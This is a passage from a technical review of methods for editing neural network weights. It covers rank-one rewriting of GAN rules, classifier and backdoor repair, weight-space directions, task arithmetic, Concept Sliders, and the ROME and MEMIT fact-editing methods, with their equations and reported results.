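Fewer directions make the edit more specific. To reduce the number, Bau and colleagues multiplied the keys by $C^{-1/2}$, which removes correlations common across the layer. They kept the few directions along which the rescaled keys were largest, then multiplied these by $C^{-1/2}$ again. With a single key, this gives back the direction $C^{-1}k_*$.

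In practice, they ran gradient descent on the layer's weights for about 2,000 steps, projecting the change in weights onto the allowed directions every 10 steps. This caused less collateral change than searching for $\Lambda$ directly.

The method also requires choosing which layer to edit. Treating a layer as a memory assumes that each location's features can be read independently of their neighbours. To test this, Bau and colleagues rendered small patches of features in isolation and used FID to compare them with patches cut from complete images. In StyleGAN2, the match was good enough at feature maps 6 to 11. They edited the seventh convolutional layer for churches and the ninth for faces.

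### Copy, paste and context

A user can't write out a 2,304-number value by hand, so Bau and colleagues built an interface that gets keys and values from pictures. To put hats on horses, the user brushes over a riding helmet in one generated image, and the program takes the layer's output features from that region as the target values. The user then pastes the helmet onto a horse's head in a second image, and the layer's input features at that spot become the keys. Finally, the user marks the heads of four other horses as context, from which the program computes the direction $d$.

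The context determines which places count as similar. With only one pasted example, the direction could reflect that horse's colour or pose as well as the presence of a head. Applying one rule took about eight seconds on a single graphics processor. The user needs no new training images, but the generator must already be able to draw the object being copied.

### Domes, trees and smiles

Bau and colleagues measured three edits on 10,000 generated images each. Two edits replaced the domes in a church generator's images, one with spires and the other with trees. For these, the researchers used a segmentation network to count how many dome pixels had changed to the target category. The third edit replaced closed lips with open-mouthed smiles. In the table below, LPIPS is measured only outside the domes or the mouth.

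They compared the method with changing one layer in any direction, with fine-tuning all the weights, and with an algorithm that finds matching points in two images and copies the edited pixels across.

| | Dome pixels changed to spires | LPIPS | Dome pixels changed to trees | LPIPS | Smiling faces | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted update | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 | 84.37% | 0.04 |
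| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 | 90.94% | 0.30 |
| All weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 | 85.78% | 0.40 |
| Copying pixels | 69.99% | 0.08 | 46.44% | 0.09 | 94.81% | 0.32 |
| Unmodified model | – | – | – | – | 78.37% | – |

In the spire edit, the restricted update changed more than twice as many dome pixels as full fine-tuning, and the LPIPS distance outside the domes was about one-eighteenth as large. This fits the overfitting argument. Much of the gain in dome pixels changed came from limiting the update to a single layer. Limiting the update's direction accounted for most of the reduction in unwanted changes elsewhere in the image.

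The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning because the baseline, as Bau and colleagues describe it, minimizes only the term for matching the examples and omits the term that penalizes other changes. That omission may explain some of the baseline's unintended changes, but it probably doesn't explain why the baseline failed to turn most domes into spires.

The tree edit was less successful, since about half of the dome pixels didn't become trees. Context made the biggest difference in this edit. When the direction came from a single image, only 39.72 per cent of the pixels changed. Trees growing from towers are also less like anything in the training photographs than spires are.

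The restricted update changed smiles less than the other methods did, raising the share of smiling faces by 6 percentage points, while copying pixels raised it by 16. But when crowd workers compared pairs of images for realism, they preferred the copied smiles 9.8 per cent of the time and the fully fine-tuned ones 8.7 per cent. They were almost evenly split between the restricted update and the unmodified model. The spire edit did reduce realism, with workers preferring the unmodified churches 63.8 per cent of the time.

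Bau and colleagues also show other edits, such as lengthening horses' tails and removing earrings from portraits. For each edit, they display the images that score highest along the edit's direction, from a random sample of 1,000. The pictures show the edit where it is most relevant, so they don't establish how often it works.

### Watermarks and reflections

The church generator had learned to reproduce the watermarks on stock photographs. Of 1,000 images it generated, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten images and first tried the unit-zeroing method from *GAN Dissection*. Zeroing the 30 units most correlated with text removed all the text from the middle but left it at the bottom of 6 images. Zeroing 60 units still left text at the bottom of 4 and began to alter the churches.

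They then computed a rank-one update, taking the context from the ten marked images and the target from one watermark that the 30-unit method had removed cleanly. The update reduced both counts to zero. So a weight edit built from a single successful activation edit worked on images where the activation edit had failed. Bau and colleagues report few changes to the rest of the picture, though they measured only the text.

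Zeroing a unit to remove text also removes whatever else that unit contributes. The rank-one update can act on a combination of all the input features, so it doesn't need the generator to have units devoted to text.

Bau and colleagues also edited a relationship between distant parts of a scene. In a generator of kitchen images, adding windows to a wall makes tabletops shinier, as it would in a real room. They produced 15 scenes in two versions, with and without windows, and a user marked the reflections. They optimized one layer to make the reflections dim with windows and bright without them. After the edit, adding windows made the tabletops duller.

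The derivation above doesn't directly cover this edit because no single place in the image supplied $k_*$. Bau and colleagues instead used gradient descent to find both the direction and $\Lambda$, limiting the change to rank one. They tried every layer and kept the sixth, which fitted the examples best. As evidence that the rule reversed, they show example pictures but give no success rate.

### Changing shapes

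Copying and pasting works for an object the generator can already generate, but a user may want a shape it never generates, such as a cat with curled ears. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) let users warp about ten generated images by dragging points on them, then trained the generator to reproduce the warps. Changing the weights reproduced one drastically warped cat, whereas the best result from searching an extended latent space for a matching code was a cat with bigger eyes.

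Their method compares finished images using LPIPS, so overfitting is a problem again. In StyleGAN, the code fed to the early layers mostly controls shape, while the code fed to the later layers mostly controls colour and texture. To reduce overfitting, the researchers kept the shape code of each warped cat and drew random texture codes. The user's warp still fits because the cat's outline stays the same, so each hand-made example can produce an unlimited number of cats with different fur.

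The later method changed one layer's weights by adding $UV$, the product of a tall matrix and a wide one, with rank at most 50. Unlike in the earlier method, both factors are learned in training, and $C$ is not used. On held-out warps of cats, the average LPIPS distance from the user's warp was 0.30 in the edited region. The copy-and-paste method, whose objective was designed for replacing objects, scored 0.53 with either a rank-1 or a rank-50 update because it didn't change the shapes.

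Wang and colleagues also found that the update doesn't have to be small. With the varied textures, training all the weights gave slightly better results than the rank-50 update. The distance was 0.28 for cats, and for horses it was 0.25 instead of the rank-50 update's 0.30. Overfitting therefore depends on the examples as well as on how many weights can change. The main advantage of the small update was that it takes 0.6 megabytes to store instead of 60. Training took 20 to 40 minutes in either case, compared with seconds for a copy-and-paste edit.

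Some edits failed or only partly worked. When users warped only the cats' left ears, the edited model couldn't produce lopsided cats. It changed both ears even when the researchers hid the right half of every example during training. They suggest that the generator has a bias towards symmetry. An attempt to make house windows hourglass-shaped affected only a few windows, perhaps because windows vary so much. Stars added to cats' foreheads appeared in the right place but were blurry.

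### Editing a classifier

The derivation also applies to networks that don't generate anything. It later became the basis of ROME, a method for editing facts in language models. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) applied it to networks that label photographs. These networks often fail on vehicles in snow, because most training photographs show vehicles on bare roads.

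The researchers took a picture of a police van and replaced the road with a snow texture. They took the keys from the layer's input for the snowy road and the values from its output for the original road. After the edit, the layer should respond to a snowy road as it does to an ordinary one. Editing with this one artificial picture reduced errors on real photographs of other vehicles in snow, such as fire trucks and school buses. Fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help.

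This edit could have made the model worse at recognising things that belong in snow, such as skis. On 246 test images containing snow, accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, or three fewer images classified correctly.

A second edit dealt with a weakness of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone attaches a piece of paper reading "iPod" to a teapot, CLIP labels the teapot an iPod. Santurkar and colleagues mapped the written word to a blank patch, again using one example, and this corrected every such error in their photographs of six kinds of household objects. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected most of them, but the fine-tuned model tended to label other images as teapots, the class in its training example, and got worse at recognizing real iPods.

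In a larger test, they used automatic tools to alter one element across many photographs, for instance by making wheels look wooden. With three examples from one class, such as cars, editing often removed more than 20 per cent of the resulting errors in *other* classes. Fine-tuning fixed errors in the class used for training, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed. When the researchers lifted the rank-one restriction, editing became much less effective, as expected from the overfitting argument.

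Skip connections carry unedited features past a layer, and these features can weaken or cancel an edit to that layer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last layer before each connection adds those features back.

*Edit at your own risk* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler method that keeps the rank low but doesn't derive the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ from a memory, and concluded that the low rank alone explains some of the effectiveness. The derived direction also seems to help, because the simpler method's edits lost more accuracy on blurred or otherwise corrupted test images.

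Brown and colleagues also found that almost every edit, by any method, made the classifier worse at recognizing corrupted images in general, a decline that ordinary test scores don't show. Rewriting did some harm, but less than fine-tuning the same layer towards the same target.

### Where the formula runs short

The matrix $C$ has an inverse only if the stored keys vary in every direction of the input space. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, argue that the update can damage existing associations when $k_*$ lies partly outside the directions that the stored keys cover. This can happen when the edit concerns a kind of image absent from the sample used to compute $C$. A change along a direction that no stored key contains does not alter the outputs for those keys, so the risk is to inputs that the sample missed,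 about which $C$ contains no information.

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by repairing classifiers that have already trained on both clean and corrupted images. In one case, an attacker has planted a pattern, called a hidden trigger, in the training images so that the network mislabels any picture containing it. The network already responds correctly to the same picture without the trigger, so the edit only needs to make it respond the same way when the trigger is present. The user has to supply a cleaned copy of at least one corrupted image.

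They also found that no single layer is always the best to edit. Their program estimates how much each layer contributes to the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and corrupted pictures, accounting for the direction in which an edit could change that layer. It edits the highest-scoring layer, then checks again.

On a small image dataset, the trigger initially worked 99.94 per cent of the time. With one cleaned image, editing the last layer reduced this to 2.57 per cent, and editing an automatically chosen layer reduced it to 1.34 per cent. Fine-tuning on one image left it at 73.07 per cent. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the trigger worked 1.61 per cent of the time after editing an automatically chosen layer and 3.01 per cent after editing the last layer. However, automatic choice lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the last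 layer.

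## Directions in the space of weights

The edits just described begin with a request. For example, a user wants hats on horses, and a program solves for the weights that produce them. Another approach is to shift the weights first and then see how the pictures change. A generator has too many possible shifts for anyone to examine them all, so the problem is to find a few worth examining.

Cherepkov and colleagues worked on this problem with StyleGAN2. They looked for directions $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_K$ in the space of weights for which the change

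$$G(z;\theta)\;\rightarrow\;G(z;\theta+t\xi_k)$$

has the same recognizable effect for every code $z$. The number $t$ sets the strength, and a negative $t$ reverses the effect. Since there is no target picture to match, a person has to inspect each direction afterwards and decide whether it does anything that deserves a name.

### Searching for shifts with distinct effects

Their first method reuses Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor, the network that predicts the direction and size of a shift from two images. To produce the second image in each training pair, the method keeps the same latent code and shifts the generator's weights, whereas Voynov and Babenko shifted the code.

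The difficulty is the number of weights. A layer with 512 input and 512 output feature maps and a 3-by-3 kernel has about 2.4 million, so 64 directions would contain about 151 million numbers to learn. Cherepkov and colleagues therefore changed one layer at a time, and within that layer they changed only the singular values. They flattened the kernel into a matrix and shifted the middle factor of its singular value decomposition:

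$$W=U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)\,V\;\rightarrow\;U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma_1+t\xi^{(1)},\dots,\sigma_n+t\xi^{(n)}\big)\,V$$

Each row of $V$ picks out one pattern in the layer's input, $\sigma_i$ scales the response to it, and a column of $U$ turns that response into output features. The shift makes some responses stronger and others weaker but leaves the patterns unchanged. In the example layer, each direction now has at most 512 numbers. Unlike a rank-one update, the change can still have full rank, because it can alter every response at once.

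The second method has no reconstructor. It looks for the shifts that change the pictures most for a given change in the weights. Let $d$ be the LPIPS distance and define

$$D(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[d^2\big(G(z;\theta),\,G(z;\theta+\delta)\big)\right]$$

With no shift, $D$ is zero, and it can't be negative, so its gradient there is also zero. For small shifts this leaves only the second-order term:

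$$D(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $D$. Among small shifts of the same length, the one along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue has the largest visual effect.

For the example layer, $H$ would have 2.4 million rows and as many columns, which is too large to store. The method only needs to multiply vectors by it, though. If $g$ is the gradient of $D$, then

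$$Hv\approx\frac{g(\varepsilon v)-g(-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

for a small $\varepsilon$. Starting from a random $v$ and multiplying by $H$ again and again turns $v$ towards the leading eigenvector. Ten rounds were enough, with the gradient averaged over 512 random codes. To get the next eigenvector, the researchers repeated the process while removing from $v$ any component along the ones they already had.

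A shift with a large effect could still change several things at once. The third method, a hybrid, trains the reconstructor on combinations of the leading eigenvectors to find distinguishable effects among the large ones. One person can check the 64 candidates from any of the methods in a few minutes.

### What the directions do

Cherepkov and colleagues compared the methods, along with a baseline that changes one singular value at a time, on the fourth layer of a generator of horse images. They took 64 directions from each method and listed the effects they could recognize.

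| Method | Effects found | Which |
|---|---|---|
| One singular value at a time | 1 | Thickness |
| Reconstructor | 3 | Thickness, rotation, distance between legs |
| LPIPS Hessian | 5 | Thickness, rotation, head size, body-to-head proportion, vertical shift |
| Hybrid | 6 | Thickness, rotation, distance between legs, body-to-head proportion, head rotation, belly size |

Even the hybrid method yielded only six named effects from 64 candidates. It also missed head size and vertical shift, which the Hessian method alone had found. Cherepkov and colleagues recommend running all three methods. The counts come from one layer and the researchers' own labelling, so they are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

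The kind of effect a shift has depends on the layer. In the horse generator, shifts to early layers changed the whole animal, such as its size or the length of its legs. Middle layers affected the shape of particular parts, such as the head. Later layers changed colours in particular places, for example by whitening the legs, adding greenery or removing the background, and the last ones the researchers examined changed the overall lighting. The other generators followed much the same order. Wang and colleagues relied on a similar order when they varied the texture codes of warped cats and kept the shape codes fixed.

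The researchers measured how local the effects are by averaging the squared pixel differences between original and shifted faces over 1,600 latent codes and 20 shift strengths. The nose-length direction also changed the eyes and mouth slightly, because the longest noses overlap them. For wheel rotation, they mapped the differences for a single car, and only the regions around its wheels changed.

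They also plotted FID against the strength of the shift, using 50,000 images for each point. They first adjusted the scales by hand so that every method's strongest shift gave the same wheel size. Changing one singular value damaged realism more than the other methods did, and none of the other three was clearly best. FID rose much faster when the wheels shrank than when they grew. Cherepkov and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, which include cars with big wheels but none without wheels. If they are right, part of the rise reflects how unusual the requested cars are, the same problem FID has with horses in hats.

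Weight shifts have a practical advantage for editing photographs. An editor first has to find a code that reproduces the photograph, which works better in $\mathcal{W}+$ than in $\mathcal{W}$. Because the shift doesn't change the code, it can be applied to a photograph embedded in either space. Weight shifts also worked in pix2pixHD, a network that turns a labelled map of a street scene into a picture. They gave control over features such as road markings and headlights that a user might otherwise have had no direct way to adjust.

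### Trying to copy a weight shift with a latent shift

Latent steering can only produce images that the original generator can already make. Are the new effects outside that set, or did earlier searches of the latent space just miss them? Cherepkov and colleagues took the direction that enlarges a car's wheels and looked for a latent shift $h$ that would do the same thing:

$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}_z\left\lVert G(z+h;\theta)-G(z;\theta+\xi)\right\rVert_2^2$$

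They tried this in $\mathcal{Z}$, in $\mathcal{W}$ and in the activations just before the layer they had changed. None of the shifts reproduced the larger wheels properly. Searches in $\mathcal{W}+$ also failed for three other directions, which changed the width of faces, the size of horses' heads and the walls of churches. The evidence is example pictures, without error figures.

The researchers conclude that latent codes cannot produce these effects at all. The experiment supports something narrower, because $h$ sits outside the average over $z$. The search therefore wants one shift that suits every car. Write $e(z,h)$ for the error on code $z$ after a shift $h$. Then

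$$\min_h\,\mathbb{E}_z\,[e(z,h)]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\min_h\,e(z,h)\Big]$$

The experiment found that the left-hand side is too large. The right-hand side, where each code gets its own shift, could still be zero.

Suppose an image is a single number, and a generator produces it by multiplying a code by a weight of 1. Doubling the weight makes the codes 1 and −1 give 2 and −2. The best constant shift for imitating this edit on both codes is zero, because any shift that reduces the error for one code increases it by more for the other. The original generator can still produce both new images, from the codes 2 and −2.

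Similarly, each car may have another code that gives the same car with bigger wheels, but the direction to that code may differ from car to car. Zhuang and colleagues had already found that letting the direction depend on the code made possible some edits that a shared direction could not make. Babenko also worked with Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues on an alternative to straight-line shifts. *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing* describes the movement of a code with a differential equation, which lets the direction change along the way. Cherepkov and colleagues did not test a shift that varies with the input.

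The use of pixel error is a second weakness. A latent shift that enlarges the wheels but also moves the car slightly left changes pixels along every edge of the car, so it could score worse than a shift that does nothing, even though a person would say it had worked. A search that used LPIPS might have produced a different result.

The experiment shows that one constant shift, fitted by pixel error, is not enough to copy these weight shifts. This is expected for activations just before the layer, since a change to a weight matrix adds a different amount for each input. Weight and latent directions can also produce some of the same effects. Cherepkov and colleagues found a weight direction that opens people's eyes, and GANSpace had already found a latent direction that does the same.

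The best evidence that some weight edits produce images no latent code can match is Wang and colleagues' warped cat. They searched for a code that would reproduce that one picture and failed, even though the code didn't have to work for any other cat. But this was one drastic warp, and a failed search can't prove that no code exists.

### Subtracting one model from another

Anyone who has two versions of the same model can get a direction without a search. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on some task and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

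$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\lambda\tau$$

A task vector $\tau$ is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the original model's weights. Adding $\lambda\tau$ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model when $\lambda=1$. The interesting cases are negative $\lambda$ and sums of several task vectors.

To make the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned it on offensive internet comments, after which a classifier labelled 57 per cent of its outputs toxic. They then moved the original weights in the opposite direction to the change produced by fine-tuning. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 per cent to 0.8 per cent of 1,000 samples. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on inoffensive comments gave worse results, with 1.8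 per cent toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Changing the weights by a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result.

Adding task vectors to a model combines their skills. With eight image-classification tasks, a model given two task vectors kept on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tuned models, and the best model built from all eight vectors kept 91.2 per cent. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that the vectors interfere so little because they are nearly at right angles. The angles are suggestive, but two random vectors with that many entries would also be nearly at right angles. It is more telling that the vectors for related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers, were noticeably closer together.

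Vectors can also complete an analogy. Suppose someone has photographs of dogs and lions but only has sketches of dogs. The estimate for sketches of lions is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{sketch lion}}=\tau_{\text{sketch dog}}+\left(\tau_{\text{real lion}}-\tau_{\text{real dog}}\right)$$

In similar experiments with many more classes, the estimated vector raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points without any training images from the missing group. Training on about a hundred labelled examples would have produced a similar gain.

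Adding or subtracting weights requires models with the same architecture, and Ilharco and colleagues only combined models that had started from the same pretrained weights. Combining separately trained models is riskier because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that swapping two neurons, and making the matching swap in the next layer, leaves the network's function unchanged. Two networks trained separately may therefore do similar things with their neurons in different orders, and subtracting one network's weights from the other's would then mix up unrelated neurons.

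Task arithmetic compares well with newer merging methods, although its gains are small when the merged models are a varied collection. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested six merging methods on four language models, using twelve fine-tuned versions of each that other people had published, and evaluated the results on 16 benchmarks. Simple addition of task vectors was the only method that reliably beat the original model and every fine-tuned version, generally by less than 1 per cent on average. Newer methods designed to reduce interference mostly stayed close to the original model.

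*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to those methods. It reports that merged models keep their source models' abilities most consistently when the models are similar in size, the tasks are related and the method deals with interference. The two accounts are compatible, since keeping existing skills is easier than outperforming the best source model.

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including unwanted changes. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) tries to deal with the unwanted changes by splitting each vector into a part shared with other vectors and a part unique to it.

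### Training a slider

A person who wants an age slider for a text-to-image model may have no suitable fine-tuned model to subtract. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train the direction from a pair of contrasting prompts. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a small addition:

$$W=W_0+\alpha BA$$

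The product $BA$ has low rank, like the update that Wang and colleagues trained for their warped cats.

For an age slider, the target prompt $c_t$ might be "person", with "old person" as $c_+$ and "young person" as $c_-$. The frozen model predicts the noise in the same partly noisy picture $x$ three times, once for each prompt. These predictions give a training target:

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x,c_t)+\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta}(x,c_+)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x,c_-)\right]$$

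Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the model makes this prediction when its prompt contains only "person". After training, $\alpha$ works as the slider. Gandikota and colleagues leave the addition off for the first denoising steps to keep the picture's layout.

As in InterFaceGAN, age was entangled with other attributes. To separate them, the method adds the same extra words, such as the name of a race, to both prompts and sums the differences over a list of such words. With this step, the age slider changed the apparent race or gender in 10 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent without it. Training without the low-rank restriction raised the rate from 10 to 19 per cent and increased the LPIPS distance to the original images from 0.06 to 0.23.

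One slider changes hands from badly drawn to realistic. Raters judged the hands distorted in 62 per cent of 150 images from Stable Diffusion XL, and in 22 per cent of 150 images made with the slider from the same prompts and starting noise. In about 80 per cent of 250 pairs, raters found the image made with a more general "repair" slider more realistic. FID was misleading, because it improved when the researchers moved the slider towards more distortion.

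*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) makes sliders without training or changing the weights. It computes the three predictions at each denoising step and combines them with the formula above. On ten image concepts, this scored 3.56, against 3.11 for trained sliders, on the paper's own measure, which rewards a wide and even range and penalizes changes to the rest of the picture.

The trained slider thus stores in the weights an approximation of something the frozen model can compute while it runs. Changing the weights makes generation faster. An image took 9.5 seconds with FreeSliders and 6.5 seconds with a trained slider, which took 22 minutes to train. By those timings, the time saved makes up for the training time after about 440 images.

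Concept Sliders are still a standard comparison. *CASL* (2026), a method for interpreting diffusion models, uses them as its baseline for controllable editing. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) applies a related idea to a newer image-editing model, training one small LoRA whose sign determines whether the lights in a scene turn on or off.

Researchers have also found directions in diffusion models without naming a target first. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates about 5,000 images from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", passes them through CLIP and runs PCA on the resulting vectors. For each component, it then trains a LoRA that moves images along that component. Finding 64 directions this way takes less than two hours on one graphics processor.

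The components are at right angles in CLIP's space, which keeps the sliders from duplicating one another, as the reconstructor did for Cherepkov and colleagues. In a user study, people judged images made with random combinations of these sliders more diverse than the unmodified model's in 72.4 per cent of comparisons. The unmodified model was a fast, compressed one, which tend to produce less varied images. People also judged the slider images more diverse than the full model's in 65.3 per cent of comparisons.

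### A space of personalized models

GANSpace and InterFaceGAN each start from a large collection of latent codes. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid and colleagues (2024) apply the same two techniques to a large collection of models. They fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion about 65,000 times, each time on pictures of one synthetic person, so that each model generates images of that person when prompted. The fine-tuning used rank-one LoRAs in the cross-attention layers, and each model can be represented by about 100,000 numbers.

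The researchers ran PCA on these lists and kept the first 1,000 components, a space they named weights2weights. Every model also had labels for attributes of its person, such as a beard or narrow eyes. The edit follows InterFaceGAN, except that $n$ now comes from a boundary between, say, models of bearded and of beardless people:

$$\theta_{\text{edit}}=\theta+\alpha n$$

The edit changes the model rather than a single picture, so the person has a beard in every picture the model generates, whatever the prompt.

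Dravid and colleagues compared the weights2weights edits with Concept Sliders and with adding words to the prompt. They used a face-recognition network to check whether the person was still recognizable, with higher scores meaning a closer match. For narrower eyes, the weights2weights edit scored 0.72, Concept Sliders 0.53 and prompting 0.52. The ranking is not very surprising, since the weights2weights directions come from models of individual people and Concept Sliders were not designed for editing one person's identity.

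The space is also useful for learning a face from a single photograph. Ordinary fine-tuning on one picture overfit and scored 0.43 for recognizability. When Dravid and colleagues restricted weight changes to the 1,000 components, the score rose to 0.64, close to the 0.69 from fine-tuning on several pictures. Restricting the direction of weight changes prevented overfitting here much as it did in the spire and dome edits, although the allowed directions come from other models' weights instead of a layer's keys. However, the space can't represent faces with features that are rare in the collection.

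*ImageGem* (2025) later confirmed the basic finding. It built a similar space from LoRAs that users had made for Stable Diffusion XL and found a direction from anime to realistic style. The LoRAs had different ranks, so it first reduced them to a common size.

Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) returned to the original collection in *Adapters as Data*. Moving along a linear direction in the raw weights again gradually turned a full head of hair into a bald one. They also note that the 64,974 models represent only 9,256 different people, so the collection has about a seventh of the variety its size suggests.

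They mainly wanted to see what happens away from the existing models. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each LoRA into a code and reconstructs it, and then added random noise either to the codes or directly to the weights. With enough noise in the weights, the pictures broke down into texture. Comparable noise in the codes distorted the faces but left them recognizable as faces. Moving in a straight line through the raw weights therefore works for moderate edits, but the region of usable models around that line is narrower than in the autoencoder's code space.

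## Editing facts and concepts in language and text-to-image models

Suppose a user wants a language model to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The update that put hats on horses could do this if the user had a key for the Space Needle and a value for being in Paris. In an image generator, the user supplies both by copying and pasting, but nobody can paste a fact into a language model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to compute the key and the value instead, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

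### ROME step by step

An MLP layer in a transformer has two matrices with a nonlinearity between them. ROME treats the second matrix, $W$, as the memory. The vector entering $W$ is the key, and the vector leaving it, which the layer adds to the residual stream, is the value. The edit targets one middle layer at the last token of the subject's name, because causal tracing had shown that MLP activations there strongly influence the recall of a fact.

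The key should stand for the Space Needle in any sentence, but the activation at that token also depends on the words before it. Meng and colleagues therefore put 50 short random texts $x_j$ in front of the name $s$, run the model on each and average the results:

$$k_*=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}k(x_j+s)$$

The value is harder to find, since no one knows in advance which vector will make the model answer "Paris". To find one, they overwrite the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$ and adjust $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

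$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z\left(o^*\mid x_j+p\right)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_z$ gives the model's predictions with $z$ in place, $p$ is the prompt and $o^*$ is the new answer. The first term gets smaller as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second penalizes changes from the unmodified model's predictions after $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The weights don't change during this search, so it amounts to activation steering for one subject.

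The last step stores the resulting vector $v_*$ with the rank-one update that Bau and colleagues derived, $W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, where $C$ is now computed from the layer's keys on a sample of Wikipedia text. In the GPT models that Meng and colleagues edited, the output of $W$ goes straight into the residual stream, so the formula gives $\Lambda$ without the search that StyleGAN needs.

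### Following one edit outwards

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. Before the edit, a model rarely gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, so it can't score well from its training alone. Each test compares the probabilities of the new answer and the true one. The new answer should be more likely for the edited prompt and its paraphrases, while the true answer should stay more likely for neighbouring facts, which concern similar subjects that share the original answer. The table gives the share of correct comparisons in the original 2022 results for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

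| | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning with no limit on weight changes spread the new answer to subjects that should have kept the old one, while fine-tuning with a limit often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME mostly avoided both problems.

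One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. GPT-2 XL had written that he collaborated with Marie Curie on radiation research, but after the edit it wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. The edit carried over to differently worded prompts, including one that doesn't mention his field. Given the opening "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", the model added that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

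The ROME edit also did not affect the model's output about Robert Millikan, another physicist, which still described him as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. With two other methods, which train a separate network to predict weight changes, the output changed Millikan's field to medicine as well.

The edit handles logical consequences less well. If Curie had been a doctor, someone else would presumably have shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. But a question about the prize that doesn't mention Curie never produces Curie's key, so the edit should have almost no effect on the answer. Because the edit mainly affects inputs that produce that key, it protects facts about Millikan but also fails to update other facts that depend on the new one.

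An edit may not carry over when the sentence is reversed. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, because they have different subjects. They also warn that an edited model will produce new claims that are plausible but probably false.

Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME against text from models edited with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference the automatic fluency score had not shown.

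### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands together. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the new keys and those of $V_1$ the new values, and let $C_0$ summarize the existing keys. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error on old and new pairs together, and the solution is

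$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\left(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1},\qquad R=V_1-W_0K_1$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that the objectives of ROME and MEMIT differ mainly in that ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT only penalizes deviations from it. With a single new key $k$, both methods change $W$ in the same direction, but MEMIT makes only a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the requested change, where $q=k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k$.

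In the earlier example with stored keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the user wanted $(1,0)$ to return $(1,2)$ instead of itself. Because $q$ is 1 in that example, MEMIT's formula would make $(1,0)$ return $(1,1)$, halfway between the old and new values. In practice, the editor sets the balance by multiplying $C_0$ by a constant.

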